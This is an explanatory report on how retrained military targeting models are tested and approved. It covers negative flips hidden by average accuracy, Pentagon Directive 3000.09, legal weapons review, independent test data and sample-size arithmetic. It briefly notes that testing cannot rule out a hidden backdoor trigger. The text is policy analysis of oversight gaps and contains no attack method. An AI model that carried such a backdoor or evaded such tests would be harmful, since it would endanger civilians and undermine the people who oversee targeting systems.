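# Validating Retrained Military Targeting Models Without Human Testers

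## Who approves a retrained targeting model and what the approval covers

A targeting model is a machine-learning model whose output nominates, ranks or identifies targets for an armed force. Some run inside a weapon, and others run in software that advises people. Many are also perception models, which detect, classify or track objects in images, radar returns or other sensor data. Opponents repaint their vehicles, change tactics and build decoys, and a model may well mistake a decoy that wasn't in its training data for the real thing. Militaries therefore retrain the model on new or added data to produce a new version. Before anyone uses that version in combat, someone has to confirm that it works and can still do everything the old version could.

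In the United States, several offices share the work of approving a retrained targeting model, and they have less and less time to do it. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects updates "in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He was comparing this with older command software, which was upgraded every couple of years, leaving time for several rounds of testing. Automated tests are the obvious way to go faster, but whether they could replace human testers depends on what those testers do now.

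### A new decoy

In a hypothetical case, an army flies small armed drones whose cameras feed a vehicle detector. The detector puts a box and a label on anything it classes as a tank, truck or missile launcher, and an operator decides whether to strike. The enemy then sets out inflatable launchers with heaters inside, so that they glow in infrared like real ones. The detector labels them as launchers, and operators waste munitions on the decoys.

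The repair starts with a labeller, who goes through recent drone footage and labels each object, adding decoys as a new category. The labeller may not be able to tell a decoy from a launcher from the air either, and may need a strike report or another sensor to identify it. A wrong label can end up in both the training data and the test data, and in the test data it makes a correct answer count as an error.

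Next the developer retrains the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn an image into a label, to reduce its errors on labelled examples called the training data. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Developers use validation data to compare settings during training and decide when to stop. Held-out data play no part in training or validation. Testers use them only to measure the finished model, because a model can fit its training images so closely that it does well on them and badly on anything else. Developers typically hold out 10 to 30 percent of their examples for this test.

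Developmental testers then look for faults and check the new version against its technical requirements. As part of this work, they run a regression test, a fixed set of checks repeated on every new version to catch anything the old version did correctly but the new one doesn't. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) treats such testing as a requirement when a force retrains a model under operational conditions.

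Operational testers mount the detector on the drone, have soldiers fly it over ground with decoys, smoke and civilian traffic, and judge whether the crews can do their mission with it. The Department of Defense's manual for this stage, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), has them evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its human operators. It also calls for an independent test dataset that the developers never see. A good score on stored images is no substitute for this stage because, as the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) points out, technical measures may not track operational performance.

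Three more people are involved before the drone flies. An authorizing official, the named person who accepts the cybersecurity risk, decides whether the new software may run on military networks. A lawyer reviews whether soldiers can use the weapon lawfully. A commander decides to use the new version in an actual operation, perhaps without knowing that nobody tested it in snow.

It is less clear how much of this chain is repeated when a single detector is retrained. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, the need for new verification and validation depends on the nature of the change, so someone has to decide how big a change the decoy update is. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, the armed services had not yet published any standards for validating machine-learning models.

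### How a better score can hide a loss

Testers describe a detector mainly by its precision, the share of the objects it flags that are targets, and its recall, the share of the real targets that it flags. Suppose the held-out set has 2,000 images, 400 of them with a vehicle and 1,600 with decoys, farm buildings or empty fields. The old detector flags 380 images, and 342 of those show a vehicle. Its precision is 342/380, or 90 percent, and its recall is 342/400, or 85.5 percent. Accuracy, the share of all images it gets right, is a poor guide here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 80 percent of the time.

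If the developer lowers the score at which the detector flags an object, recall goes up and precision usually goes down. The right balance depends on how bad a missed launcher is compared with a strike on a tractor. The Department of Defense guidebook makes testers responsible for checking, together with the soldiers who will use the system, that the training and scoring reflect that balance.

Now the retrained version flags 360 images, 342 of them correctly. Precision has risen to 95 percent, because the detector passes over most of the decoys, and recall is exactly what it was. That looks like a clean improvement. But they need not be the same 342 vehicles. The new version may have gained 20 that the old one missed and lost 20 that the old one found, and all 20 losses may be trucks under tarpaulins, because training on inflatables tied loose fabric to the decoy label. A unit whose enemy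 covers its trucks now has a worse detector than before. (Whether 20 images are enough to be sure of this is a matter of sample size.)

Researchers call each such loss a negative flip, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines as an example that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of test examples that flip this way. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured it on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, after adding new categories to a classifier, a situation close to the decoy case. With ordinary retraining, the error on the old categories rose only from 25.55 to 28.40 percent, because gains on some images offset most of the losses on the 9.15 percent that flipped from right to wrong. In a second comparison, the new model was better overall on the old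 categories, with an error of 22.32 percent, but 6.14 percent of the images still flipped from right to wrong. The researchers' own training method lowered the flip rate in the first comparison from 9.15 to about 6 percent.

Those are photographs of dogs and teapots, and the rate for launchers in infrared images could be higher or lower. Testers still have to compare the two versions image by image and by type of object, because average accuracy can improve even when the new version stops recognizing a whole group of vehicles.

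If a programmer adds a rule about heaters and inflatable outlines to ordinary code, an engineer can trace which other parts of the program depend on the changed lines and test those. A neural network, however, computes every label from a shared set of weights. Write *f*(*x*, *w*) for the score that the network gives to image *x* with weights *w*. Retraining moves the weights by Δ*w* to improve the scores on the training images. The score of any other image *x′* then changes by roughly ∇*f*(*x′*, *w*) · Δ*w*, which is the score's sensitivity to each weight times how far that weight moved, summed over all the weights. Retraining on images of decoys can therefore change the scores for covered trucks. Developers can limit the damage by keeping old examples in the training data or freezing some of the weights, but neither method rules it out.

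Ricci and colleagues explain that each added category tends to shrink the margin of the others, which is the lead of the correct label's score over the runner-up's. A smaller shift is then enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. A retrained model can also behave differently without any new data, because several training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. The Department of Defense manual has testers allow for this.

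The Department of Defense guidebook abandons comprehensive testing as a goal for many AI components. No theory predicts how such a model will behave between two test points, so good results at both are weak evidence of how it will perform between them.

### Three meanings of "approved"

An officer who hears that the new detector is "approved" could take the word in three ways.

Approval may mean that testers have measured the system's performance and that someone with the authority to judge the results has found them adequate for the mission.

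Approval may mean that the cybersecurity risk is acceptable. The authorizing official decides this by considering questions such as whether an intruder could reach the network through the software or alter the model file on its way to the drone. A detector can pass on all these points and still miss every covered truck. The Department of Defense guidebook places cybersecurity certification before operational testing, so the certificate is issued before anyone has seen the system work in realistic conditions. Under continuous authorization, a standing permission to release software updates, a new version may go out without a new signature, and it is easy to mistake that speed for a quick check of targeting performance. Software developers also face pressure to move quickly. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated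 Mission Software", which covers AI-assisted development, took effect on 8 September 2026.

Approval may also mean that the weapon is lawful and that policy permits it. All weapons, autonomous or not, have to meet the legal requirement, as an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, points out. A weapon fails the legal review if soldiers could not use it in compliance with the law of armed conflict. Department of Defense policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires senior officials to approve certain systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The hypothetical drone does not need this approval because an operator picks each target.

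This approval depends heavily on how a force uses the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves but reportedly wait for an operator to decide on the attack. If an army dropped that step, the same drone with the same weights could need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials. The approval can also stay the same when the weights change. A lawyer has to rely on testers to know whether crews using the detector can tell a launcher from a fuel truck, and test results from the old version do not show whether they can do so with the new one.

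### Five jobs in one signature

A sign-off is a named person's decision that a force may use a version, and that person answers for it. It looks like a single act, but there are five jobs in it:

1. choosing what to test
2. measuring
3. judging whether the result is good enough
4. answering for the decision
5. being able to refuse

Measuring is the easiest task to automate. In the Department of Defense guidebook, tests of the stand-alone model are already expected to run mostly automatically. Choosing what to test is harder to automate because someone has to think of cases such as tarpaulins. A regression suite reruns the checks that people have put into it, and those checks probably don't cover the enemy's next trick. The guidebook says there are generally no good metrics for whether a dataset matches the conditions a system will meet, so expert judgement has to suffice until later testing.

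Measuring a model's performance is separate from judging whether it is good enough, because that judgement depends on how the model will be used. A recall of 85.5 percent might be enough for a scout drone that only points other sensors at a spot, but precision may matter far more for a strike drone over a town full of fuel trucks. An official can set a threshold in advance and let a program apply it. In that case the official has made the judgement, possibly before anyone had seen the new decoy.

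A person also has to answer for the result, because a test script cannot be held accountable. If a crew hits a bus a week after the update, investigators will want to know who accepted that version and on what evidence. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that a White House memorandum of June 2026 places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with external regulators. A commander can be accountable in this sense without knowing that the detector has lost the ability to detect covered trucks.

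A tester whose boss can bury a bad report or reassign its author can measure a model but cannot refuse it, even with formal authority to do so. This is the argument for an independent test office like the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff are separate from the programmes they judge. The following sections cover cases from mine-hunting drones to medical devices, which can be compared by asking who did each of these five jobs and which jobs nobody did.

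### Reliability and cooperation

Replacing human testers with automated testing raises questions of reliability and power. Would regression tests and held-out data reveal, as dependably as a good test team in the hours available, that the retrained model no longer recognizes the covered trucks? And would automation let political or military leaders keep their targeting systems current without the cooperation of independent testers?

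If the testers refuse to pass new versions, resign, or lose their office, the detectors in the field become outdated as the enemy adapts. Shanahan warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in that state can be worse than none. A leadership that wants working weapons therefore has some reason to keep its testers and listen to them. Automated testing could remove that reason, even if the tests were too weak to satisfy a careful evaluator. A leadership that cares little about hitting the wrong vehicles may only need to know that the new version still finds launchers.

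A program can block the release of any version whose recall falls by more than two points. But whoever administers the program can raise that limit to five points without having to tell anyone outside the office.

Shanahan suggested that in wartime, testing might not always have to go back to a central facility, and that units could have their own qualified people to test AI, perhaps with a special patch like graduates of Top Gun. This would save time, but the tester would presumably serve under the commander waiting for the update, which would make it awkward to refuse.

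In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous and AI systems work against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year cuts that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). With more responsibility and a third of the budget, the office would have a strong incentive to automate its testing, whether or not the automated tests were ready.

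## The US rule for weapons changed after fielding

The Pentagon has had a written rule on retesting modified autonomous weapons since 2012, and the rule has always included automated testing. The 2023 version is Section 3 of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The drone in the decoy example is semi-autonomous, so its developers have to follow Section 3 even though the drone doesn't need senior approval.

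The US rule requires any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing to go through "appropriate" verification, validation and testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must use the best methods the department has, with automated tools "whenever feasible". They must also look for new operating states, which are the system's status at a given moment, such as searching, tracking or attacking. If an update adds or alters a state, the operational test office decides what extra testing that state gets. A change to the state transition matrix, a table showing how the system can move from one state to another, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

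This vocabulary suits conventional software better than a neural network. If a programmer lets the drone attack while hovering, the matrix gains an entry that a tester can see. Retraining changes the weights but usually not the matrix. The drone still searches, alerts its operator and attacks on command, but different objects set off the alert. A detector can therefore stop detecting covered trucks entirely without gaining a new state. A tester could argue that the new "decoy" label creates one, since the drone now detects an object and withholds the alert. The glossary defines an operating state only as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which could support either view.

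The directive does not define a critical safety feature either. A detector that mistakes a bus for a launcher clearly endangers people. If it overlooks a truck under a tarpaulin, it endangers the mission and perhaps the soldiers waiting for the strike, but a programme office could argue that no safety feature has degraded. The glossary partly supports that argument. It defines failure as any loss of intended function and lists decoys among the causes, but it explains minimizing failure mainly as keeping unintended engagements to an acceptable level. A strict tester could answer that Section 3 also requires weapons to work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Still, automated checks that looked only for false alarms on civilian vehicles might satisfy the rule on changes without revealing that the detector no longer finds the trucks.

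### From "regression test" to "best-available" methods

The Department of Defense's 2012 version was shorter and in some places stricter.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Software after a change | A regression test, with automated regression tools whenever feasible | Tests by the best available methods, with automated tools such as modelling and simulation whenever feasible |
| New or revised operating states | Integrated testing of each one | "Appropriate and tailored" extra testing, as the operational test office directs |
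| Data from weapons in service | No requirement in the testing rules | Collection as the operational test office directs |
| Watching for changes that call for new tests | No requirement in the testing rules | The service that owns the weapon must provide for it |
| Reprogramming | No requirement | Tests must confirm that the autonomy algorithms can take new data rapidly |

The 2023 text drops the term "regression test". Under its wording, a programme could defend simulating the new version alone as the best method available, even though that might show that the new version performs well without showing what it has lost. The old requirement was also narrow, since it concerned safety features and operating states. A team could have complied with it without ever testing the model on a covered truck.

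The 2023 text replaced a fixed duty to run one kind of test with a duty to choose suitable tests, but it requires much more attention to weapons already in service. The owning service now has to watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. Crews who report ten missed trucks in a week, for example, give testers evidence that may not be in any stored set of images. Section 3 also applies whichever purchasing route a programme takes and whether or not the operational test office oversees it. Michael Horowitz, who directed the responsible policy office at the time, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. It was still a noticeable change for an engineer planning an update, who now had to choose which tests to run.

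The 2012 text required testing for every new operating state, whether or not the operational test office intervened. Under the 2023 text the office directs those tests, so they now depend on it having enough people to follow what the programmes are changing. The 2023 text also leaves unclear whether the office directs the retesting of ordinary updates. The phrase "as directed by" the office comes just before the requirements to collect data and to retest changes, and could apply to the data collection alone or to both.

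Under Section 3, the services must test the updated version and the test office sets standards for those tests, but the section has no pass mark and names no official who must accept the result. A named official can refuse the updated version only at the senior review.

### When a retrained weapon needs a new senior review

Autonomous weapons that fall outside a few exemptions must pass the senior review in addition to the standard weapons review (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and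 the Pentagon's AI office supports them.

The Department of Defense directive requires a modified version of an approved weapon to go through both reviews again if any of five things "substantially differ" so as to put it outside the scope of the earlier approval. The five are the system's algorithms, its intended missions, its intended environments, its intended targets and the countermeasures expected from the enemy. The directive gives no numerical threshold or test for "substantially".

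Suppose the drone in the decoy example also has a mode in which it finds and attacks missile launchers within a set area by itself, and that the senior officials approved this mode last year.

The developer now retrains the detector on pictures of real and inflatable launchers, and it gets better at telling them apart. The detector has a new label, "decoy", but the drone doesn't attack decoys, so its intended targets haven't changed. The mission and terrain haven't changed either. A programme office would probably conclude that the old approval still holds, and it would have a good case, but two items on the list leave some doubt.

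One is "algorithms". Retraining changes millions of weights but leaves the network's design and training code as they were, so it almost never changes the algorithm if that word means the code. If it means the trained model's whole way of turning images into labels, every retraining changes it, and someone has to decide how much change is too much. Average accuracy would be a poor guide, since it can hide losses like those in the photograph experiments by Ricci and colleagues.

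Other parts of the directive suggest that its drafters expected routine retraining to go ahead under the original approval. Before fielding, the reviewers must verify that tests have shown the weapon can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming would be of little use if each correction then had to wait for two rounds of senior review.

The other doubtful item is the enemy's countermeasures. If the approval file listed heated decoys, the update stays within its scope. If it listed only paint and netting, the expected countermeasures have changed, perhaps substantially. Oddly, the old detector, which the inflatables already fool, can keep flying under its approval because nobody has modified it, while the repaired one may have to go back to the senior officials. The duty to monitor weapons in service should lead someone to retest the old detector, but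 it doesn't trigger a new review.

If the developer adds mobile radars as a new target class that the drone may attack by itself, the case for a new review is much clearer, since the intended targets have changed and the officials never considered what else might look like a radar truck. Whether a new review is needed still depends on the wording of the approval. Radars fall outside an approval for "missile launchers" but arguably inside one for "air-defence vehicles". A programme that expects frequent retraining has a reason to ask for the broader wording at the start, and the reviewers would then be approving attacks on vehicles that no existing detector can recognize.

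The service that wants the update first decides whether it needs a review. The service is also the one that submits the weapon for review, and only if the service asks does the working group advise on whether a review is necessary. The directive requires Pentagon purchasing rules to make a service document any decision that a weapon is exempt, but it has no similar requirement for a decision that an earlier approval covers an update.

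There are few public precedents. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 on a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, either because none met the criteria or because those that did had waivers. Later statements were more ambiguous. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever sent a weapon back through the review because of retraining.

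### The waiver for urgent need

Under the Department of Defense directive, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the officials who conduct it asks. An army wasting munitions on inflatable decoy launchers could plausibly claim such a need. The waiver covers only the requirements for senior review, so a programme that receives one must still test its update under Section 3.

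The Department of Defense's 2012 text expressly prohibited waiving legal review, and the 2023 text dropped that prohibition. But a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, and it now mentions modifications as well as new weapons. The waiver doesn't cover that paragraph, so dropping the prohibition probably changed little.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. The notice must be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. An earlier act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have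 to tell the committees when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. A service can avoid the notice more simply by deciding that its retrained model does not "substantially" differ from the old one, because it then needs no waiver.

### Software that only advises

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Suppose the army installs the same vehicle detector, with the same weights, on an unarmed scout drone that sends coordinates to an artillery unit. If the detector fails to recognize a decoy, Section 3 covers the error on the armed drone but not on the scout, even though the scout's error could lead to a larger strike.

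Similarly, the Pentagon could treat software that ranks targets for a staff officer as part of the weapon system that carries out the strike, but the directive does not require this. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that approach, a new version of the ranking model would be a modified weapon.

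This would close a gap, but it would also cover a lot of software. Even a program that merges two radar tracks contributes to targeting, and senior officials can't review every change to it. They might not have to, because Section 3 could apply to advisory software without the senior review, as it already does to semi-autonomous weapons.

Another part of the 2026 defence act may fill some of the gap. It requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, including their testing procedures, by June 2027. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that a "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department. A targeting tool used by a staff of forty could fall below that threshold even if it informed many strikes.

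### When retraining makes a new weapon in law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether the use of a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policy. Britain and China are parties.

The article does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to such reviews, includes weapons that a state modifies after they have passed review. This is easy to apply to a missile that gets a larger warhead, but harder to apply to a detector that gets new weights every week. Lawyers can take at least three positions on the detector.

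On the narrowest view, retraining doesn't create a new weapon as long as the weapon's function and intended use stay the same. A drone that found launchers for an operator when a lawyer reviewed it still does so after retraining. Another argument for this view is that few weapons are unlawful in every use, and a commander can keep a mediocre detector away from towns. But the lawyer approved the drone based on evidence about which objects it could tell apart. If the new version confuses fuel trucks with launchers, that evidence is out of date, even if the drone's description is still accurate.

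A full review of each weekly update would either stop the updates or become a formality. The argument for reviewing every retraining is that the model's behaviour makes its use lawful or unlawful, but many changes in behaviour have no legal significance. Missing more launchers, for example, makes a detector less effective without making it less lawful. Flagging more civilian vehicles can matter legally because it may make it impossible for crews to distinguish military targets from civilian objects in the places where they use the detector.

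The middle position seems the most workable. The lawyer approves the weapon for stated targets and surroundings, with a limit on how often it may mistake protected objects for targets. Only updates that go beyond those terms need a new review. The decoy update would pass if tests showed no rise in false alarms on civilian vehicles, but the radar update would go back to the lawyer. Because the regression test becomes legal evidence, the lawyer needs to know who chose the test images and whether the developer had seen them.

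The Department of Defense directive requires legal review of an intended "modification" without the word "substantially", so updates too small to require a new senior review may still need legal review. The directive does not address whether a lawyer may approve a series of future versions in advance, but its text can be read to allow this.

### British and Chinese rules

Britain's main rule for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to all AI in British defence, whether or not the system is a weapon, so it would cover both the scout drone and the target-ranking software. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and riskier systems need more senior approval. Assurance continues throughout a system's life. Military lawyers conduct the Article 36 review separately.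 JSP 936 closes the gap for advisory software, but someone still has to judge whether a retrained version differs enough to need more testing or more senior approval.

Much less is public about China. A regulation on testing military equipment took effect there in February 2022, and state media described a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. The published summary does not specify how much of that sequence a retrained model has to repeat. In a working paper for United Nations talks the same year, China proposed banning autonomous weapons that combine five features. One is "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. A detector that engineers retrain and reissue doesn't evolve in that sense, so the ban would not cover the decoy update. The proposal also reveals little about how the Chinese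 armed forces check their own updates.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The US rule may soon change. On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, because AI capabilities are changing so fast. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and public reporting since then leaves it unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The memorandum does not suspend the existing directive, so the 2023 rules stand until a replacement takes effect.

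Observers disagree about the direction of the change. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could compress testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked what would protect troops from autonomous weapons and from bad recommendations by advisory software. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards caution, after a period when the administration gave AI companies a relatively free hand.

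Gallego's worry has more support in the Pentagon's own statements. An AI strategy memo that defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, contains the phrase "speed wins" and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth followed the memo in the autumn with guidance meant to shorten approval for counter-drone weapons. Some of those weapons could already avoid the senior review, because the directive exempts weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment, such as incoming drones, provided an operator supervises and can step in. The Pentagon can buy these exempt weapons faster without changing Directive 3000.09, but they remain subject to Section 3.

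Congress may take some of these choices away from the Pentagon. The Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would write the 2023 review process into law and add criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their target selection, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures and near misses. That repository could provide new regression tests for a team that retrains detectors, since each incident is a case the old version got wrong. The less detailed House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for each use of force. As Basumallik and colleagues observe, the Senate draft does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether an urgent case could still skip the review once it is law.

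## Test data kept from the developer

Directive 3000.09 requires the services to retest a changed weapon but does not specify which data they use or who may see them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing, addresses part of this by directing testers to keep the independent test dataset from the developer.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the vehicle detector in the decoy case does. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text or images, until test procedures for them mature. Its rules therefore do not cover a language model that reads detections and drafts strike recommendations, even if they cover the detector that produces those detections. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*,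 showed no change to the manual as of July 2026.

### Four sets of data

| Dataset | What it is for | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the model's weights | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Comparing settings during training | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will do in operations | Testers only |

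The shared test set lets developers and testers score a model on the same images, so they don't argue about whose images were harder. But a developer who sees the images can learn from them, even without meaning to cheat. Testers therefore need the independent set, which the developer hasn't seen, to find out how the detector will perform in combat.

That set must not share any instances with the other three. It has to represent real operations, follow existing planning scenarios and allow for faulty inputs, and it may mix real and synthetic images. It must also combine familiar conditions with new ones. For the decoy update, it could include launchers and inflatables like those in the training footage, plus inflatables that are half empty, under nets or deep in snow. The right mix is hard to find. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers warns that results may not carry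 over to other conditions if the test data resemble the training data too closely. If the two differ too much, the model may fail without the testers learning anything useful.

The ban on shared instances still allows near-duplicates. Two frames of drone video taken a tenth of a second apart are separate instances but almost the same picture. If the developer trains on one and the tester scores the model on the other, the test mostly measures memorisation. Testers can avoid this by holding back whole flights or locations instead of single frames. They need to see the developer's data to check for overlap, and the Department of Defense manual requires the programme manager to give them the training data and the model's technical specifications.

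The programme manager and the operational test agencies must also set up a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data. The agencies then choose the hidden examples and withhold them in coordination with this agent. The manual doesn't define the term or specify whom the agent answers to. This matters because the programme manager, who also needs the detector to pass on schedule, helps to appoint someone with access to the hidden examples. An agent employed by the test agency would be harder to pressure than one whose contract the programme office renews. The guidebook expects the test community to insist on accrediting the independent data, meaning approving them for a stated use, but doesn't require it.

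The independent set must also grow. When the enemy fields a new decoy, examples of it must go into both the hidden data and the training data. Early on there may be only 60 usable pictures, and the developer can't train on any that the tester hides. Synthetic images can fill the gap, but the guidebook cautions that a model trained on them will work in the field only if they share the relevant statistical patterns with real data, and nobody knows in advance which patterns those are. Synthetic test images have the same problem. If the simulated inflatables all glow a little too evenly, a detector can score well by detecting that evenness.

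### After the detector enters service

Most of the manual's requirements for systems already in use concern planning. The programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger another operational test. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain the model, which regression tests and validation each retraining needs, and how the new results relate to earlier ones. Testers must evaluate any change in effectiveness, whether it comes from a deliberate update or from drift, a decline in performance as conditions diverge from the training data. They must also help ensure that crews receive alerts and can revert to an earlier version if a new one causes trouble. Reverting would only partly solve the decoy problem, since the old detector would find the covered trucks again but would also resume wasting munitions on inflatables.

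This manual already requires testers to automate regression testing "to the maximum extent possible". It says the independent set should grow to cover the conditions of use "with statistical significance", but sets no minimum size, no pass mark and no limit on how often testers may reuse the same images. It also doesn't require them to compare versions class by class. A programme could test fifty updates on the same 200 hidden images and argue that it had complied.

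According to the Department of Defense guidebook, continuous retraining makes fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" and means programmes will have to keep test teams and equipment that they would normally cut back once a system was in service.

### How many examples a test needs

Suppose the detector makes no mistakes on *n* images of launchers. If its true failure rate is *p* and the images are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

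(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A run without errors on 300 images is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 percent, and one on 3,000 images with a rate of up to 0.1 percent. If the testers withhold 20 of the 60 decoy pictures and the detector gets all 20 right, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent (the approximation gives 15). Three thousand frames from four flights don't count as 3,000 independent trials. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test set, where detectors often do better than in the field. It cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

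Regression testing compares two versions, and this takes more data. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 95 to 94 percent. A score on *n* images varies by chance, with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is now the accuracy. If testers measure each version on its own set of images, the two variances add up:

(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.06)/*n* = 0.1039/*n*

Testers commonly accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80 percent chance of catching one that does, which they call 80 percent power. Under a normal distribution, these two demands correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. The one-point fall therefore has to equal 2.80 standard errors:

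*n* = 2.80² × 0.1039/0.01² ≈ 8,150 images for each version

Running both versions on the same images is much cheaper, because images that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison. Suppose the new version loses 2 percent of the images and gains 1 percent. The two versions then differ in correctness on 3 percent, and the net fall is still one point. Count each loss as −1, each gain as +1 and everything else as 0. The variance of this count for a single image is 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299, and

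*n* = 2.80² × 0.0299/0.01² ≈ 2,350 images in total

Statisticians call this a paired test. It saves fewer images as the versions diverge. If they differ on 9 percent of the images, testers need about 7,050 images to detect the same fall. That rate is quite possible, since losses alone came to 9.15 percent in one of the photograph experiments by Ricci and colleagues. A light retraining that changes few answers therefore needs fewer test images than a heavy one.

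Pairing also requires testers to be able to feed stored images to both versions of the model. According to the guidebook, the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system around it. Testers who can only fly the whole drone lose most of the advantage of pairing, because no two test flights capture exactly the same scene.

### What an average hides

Even a large paired test can miss a serious loss of accuracy on one type of object if only the total scores are compared. In an invented example, the old and new detectors both score 95 percent on 2,000 images. The new detector corrects 60 of the old one's errors but makes 60 new ones. Of the new errors, 40 are on ambulance images, and none of the corrections are. The old detector labelled 95 of the set's 100 ambulance images correctly, so the new one labels only 55 correctly.

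| | Images | Newly wrong | Newly right | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances | 100 | 40 | 0 | 95% | 55% |
| Everything else | 1,900 | 20 | 60 | 95% | 97.1% |
| Total | 2,000 | 60 | 60 | 95% | 95% |

The total shows 60 losses and 60 gains, so a paired test gives no evidence of any change, and more images of the same kind wouldn't help. For ambulances alone, all 40 changed answers went the same way. If the two versions were equally good at ambulances, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of all 40 agreeing would be less than one in 500 billion.

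Similar arithmetic applies to the covered trucks in the decoy case, where the new version lost 20. If it gained none, the chance of such a one-sided result is about one in 500,000, but only if the testers had decided beforehand to look at covered trucks. Someone who searches 20 losses for a common feature will usually find one, such as all being filmed at dawn or all facing left, and then needs fresh images to find out whether it matters.

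The 60 newly wrong images are negative flips, which can do harm beyond the errors themselves. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) traces the idea of backward compatibility to work by Bansal and colleagues, who argued that a more accurate model can still do harm if its predictions conflict with those of the version people had come to trust. This applies to a drone crew that has learned to rely on the detector to recognize ambulances.

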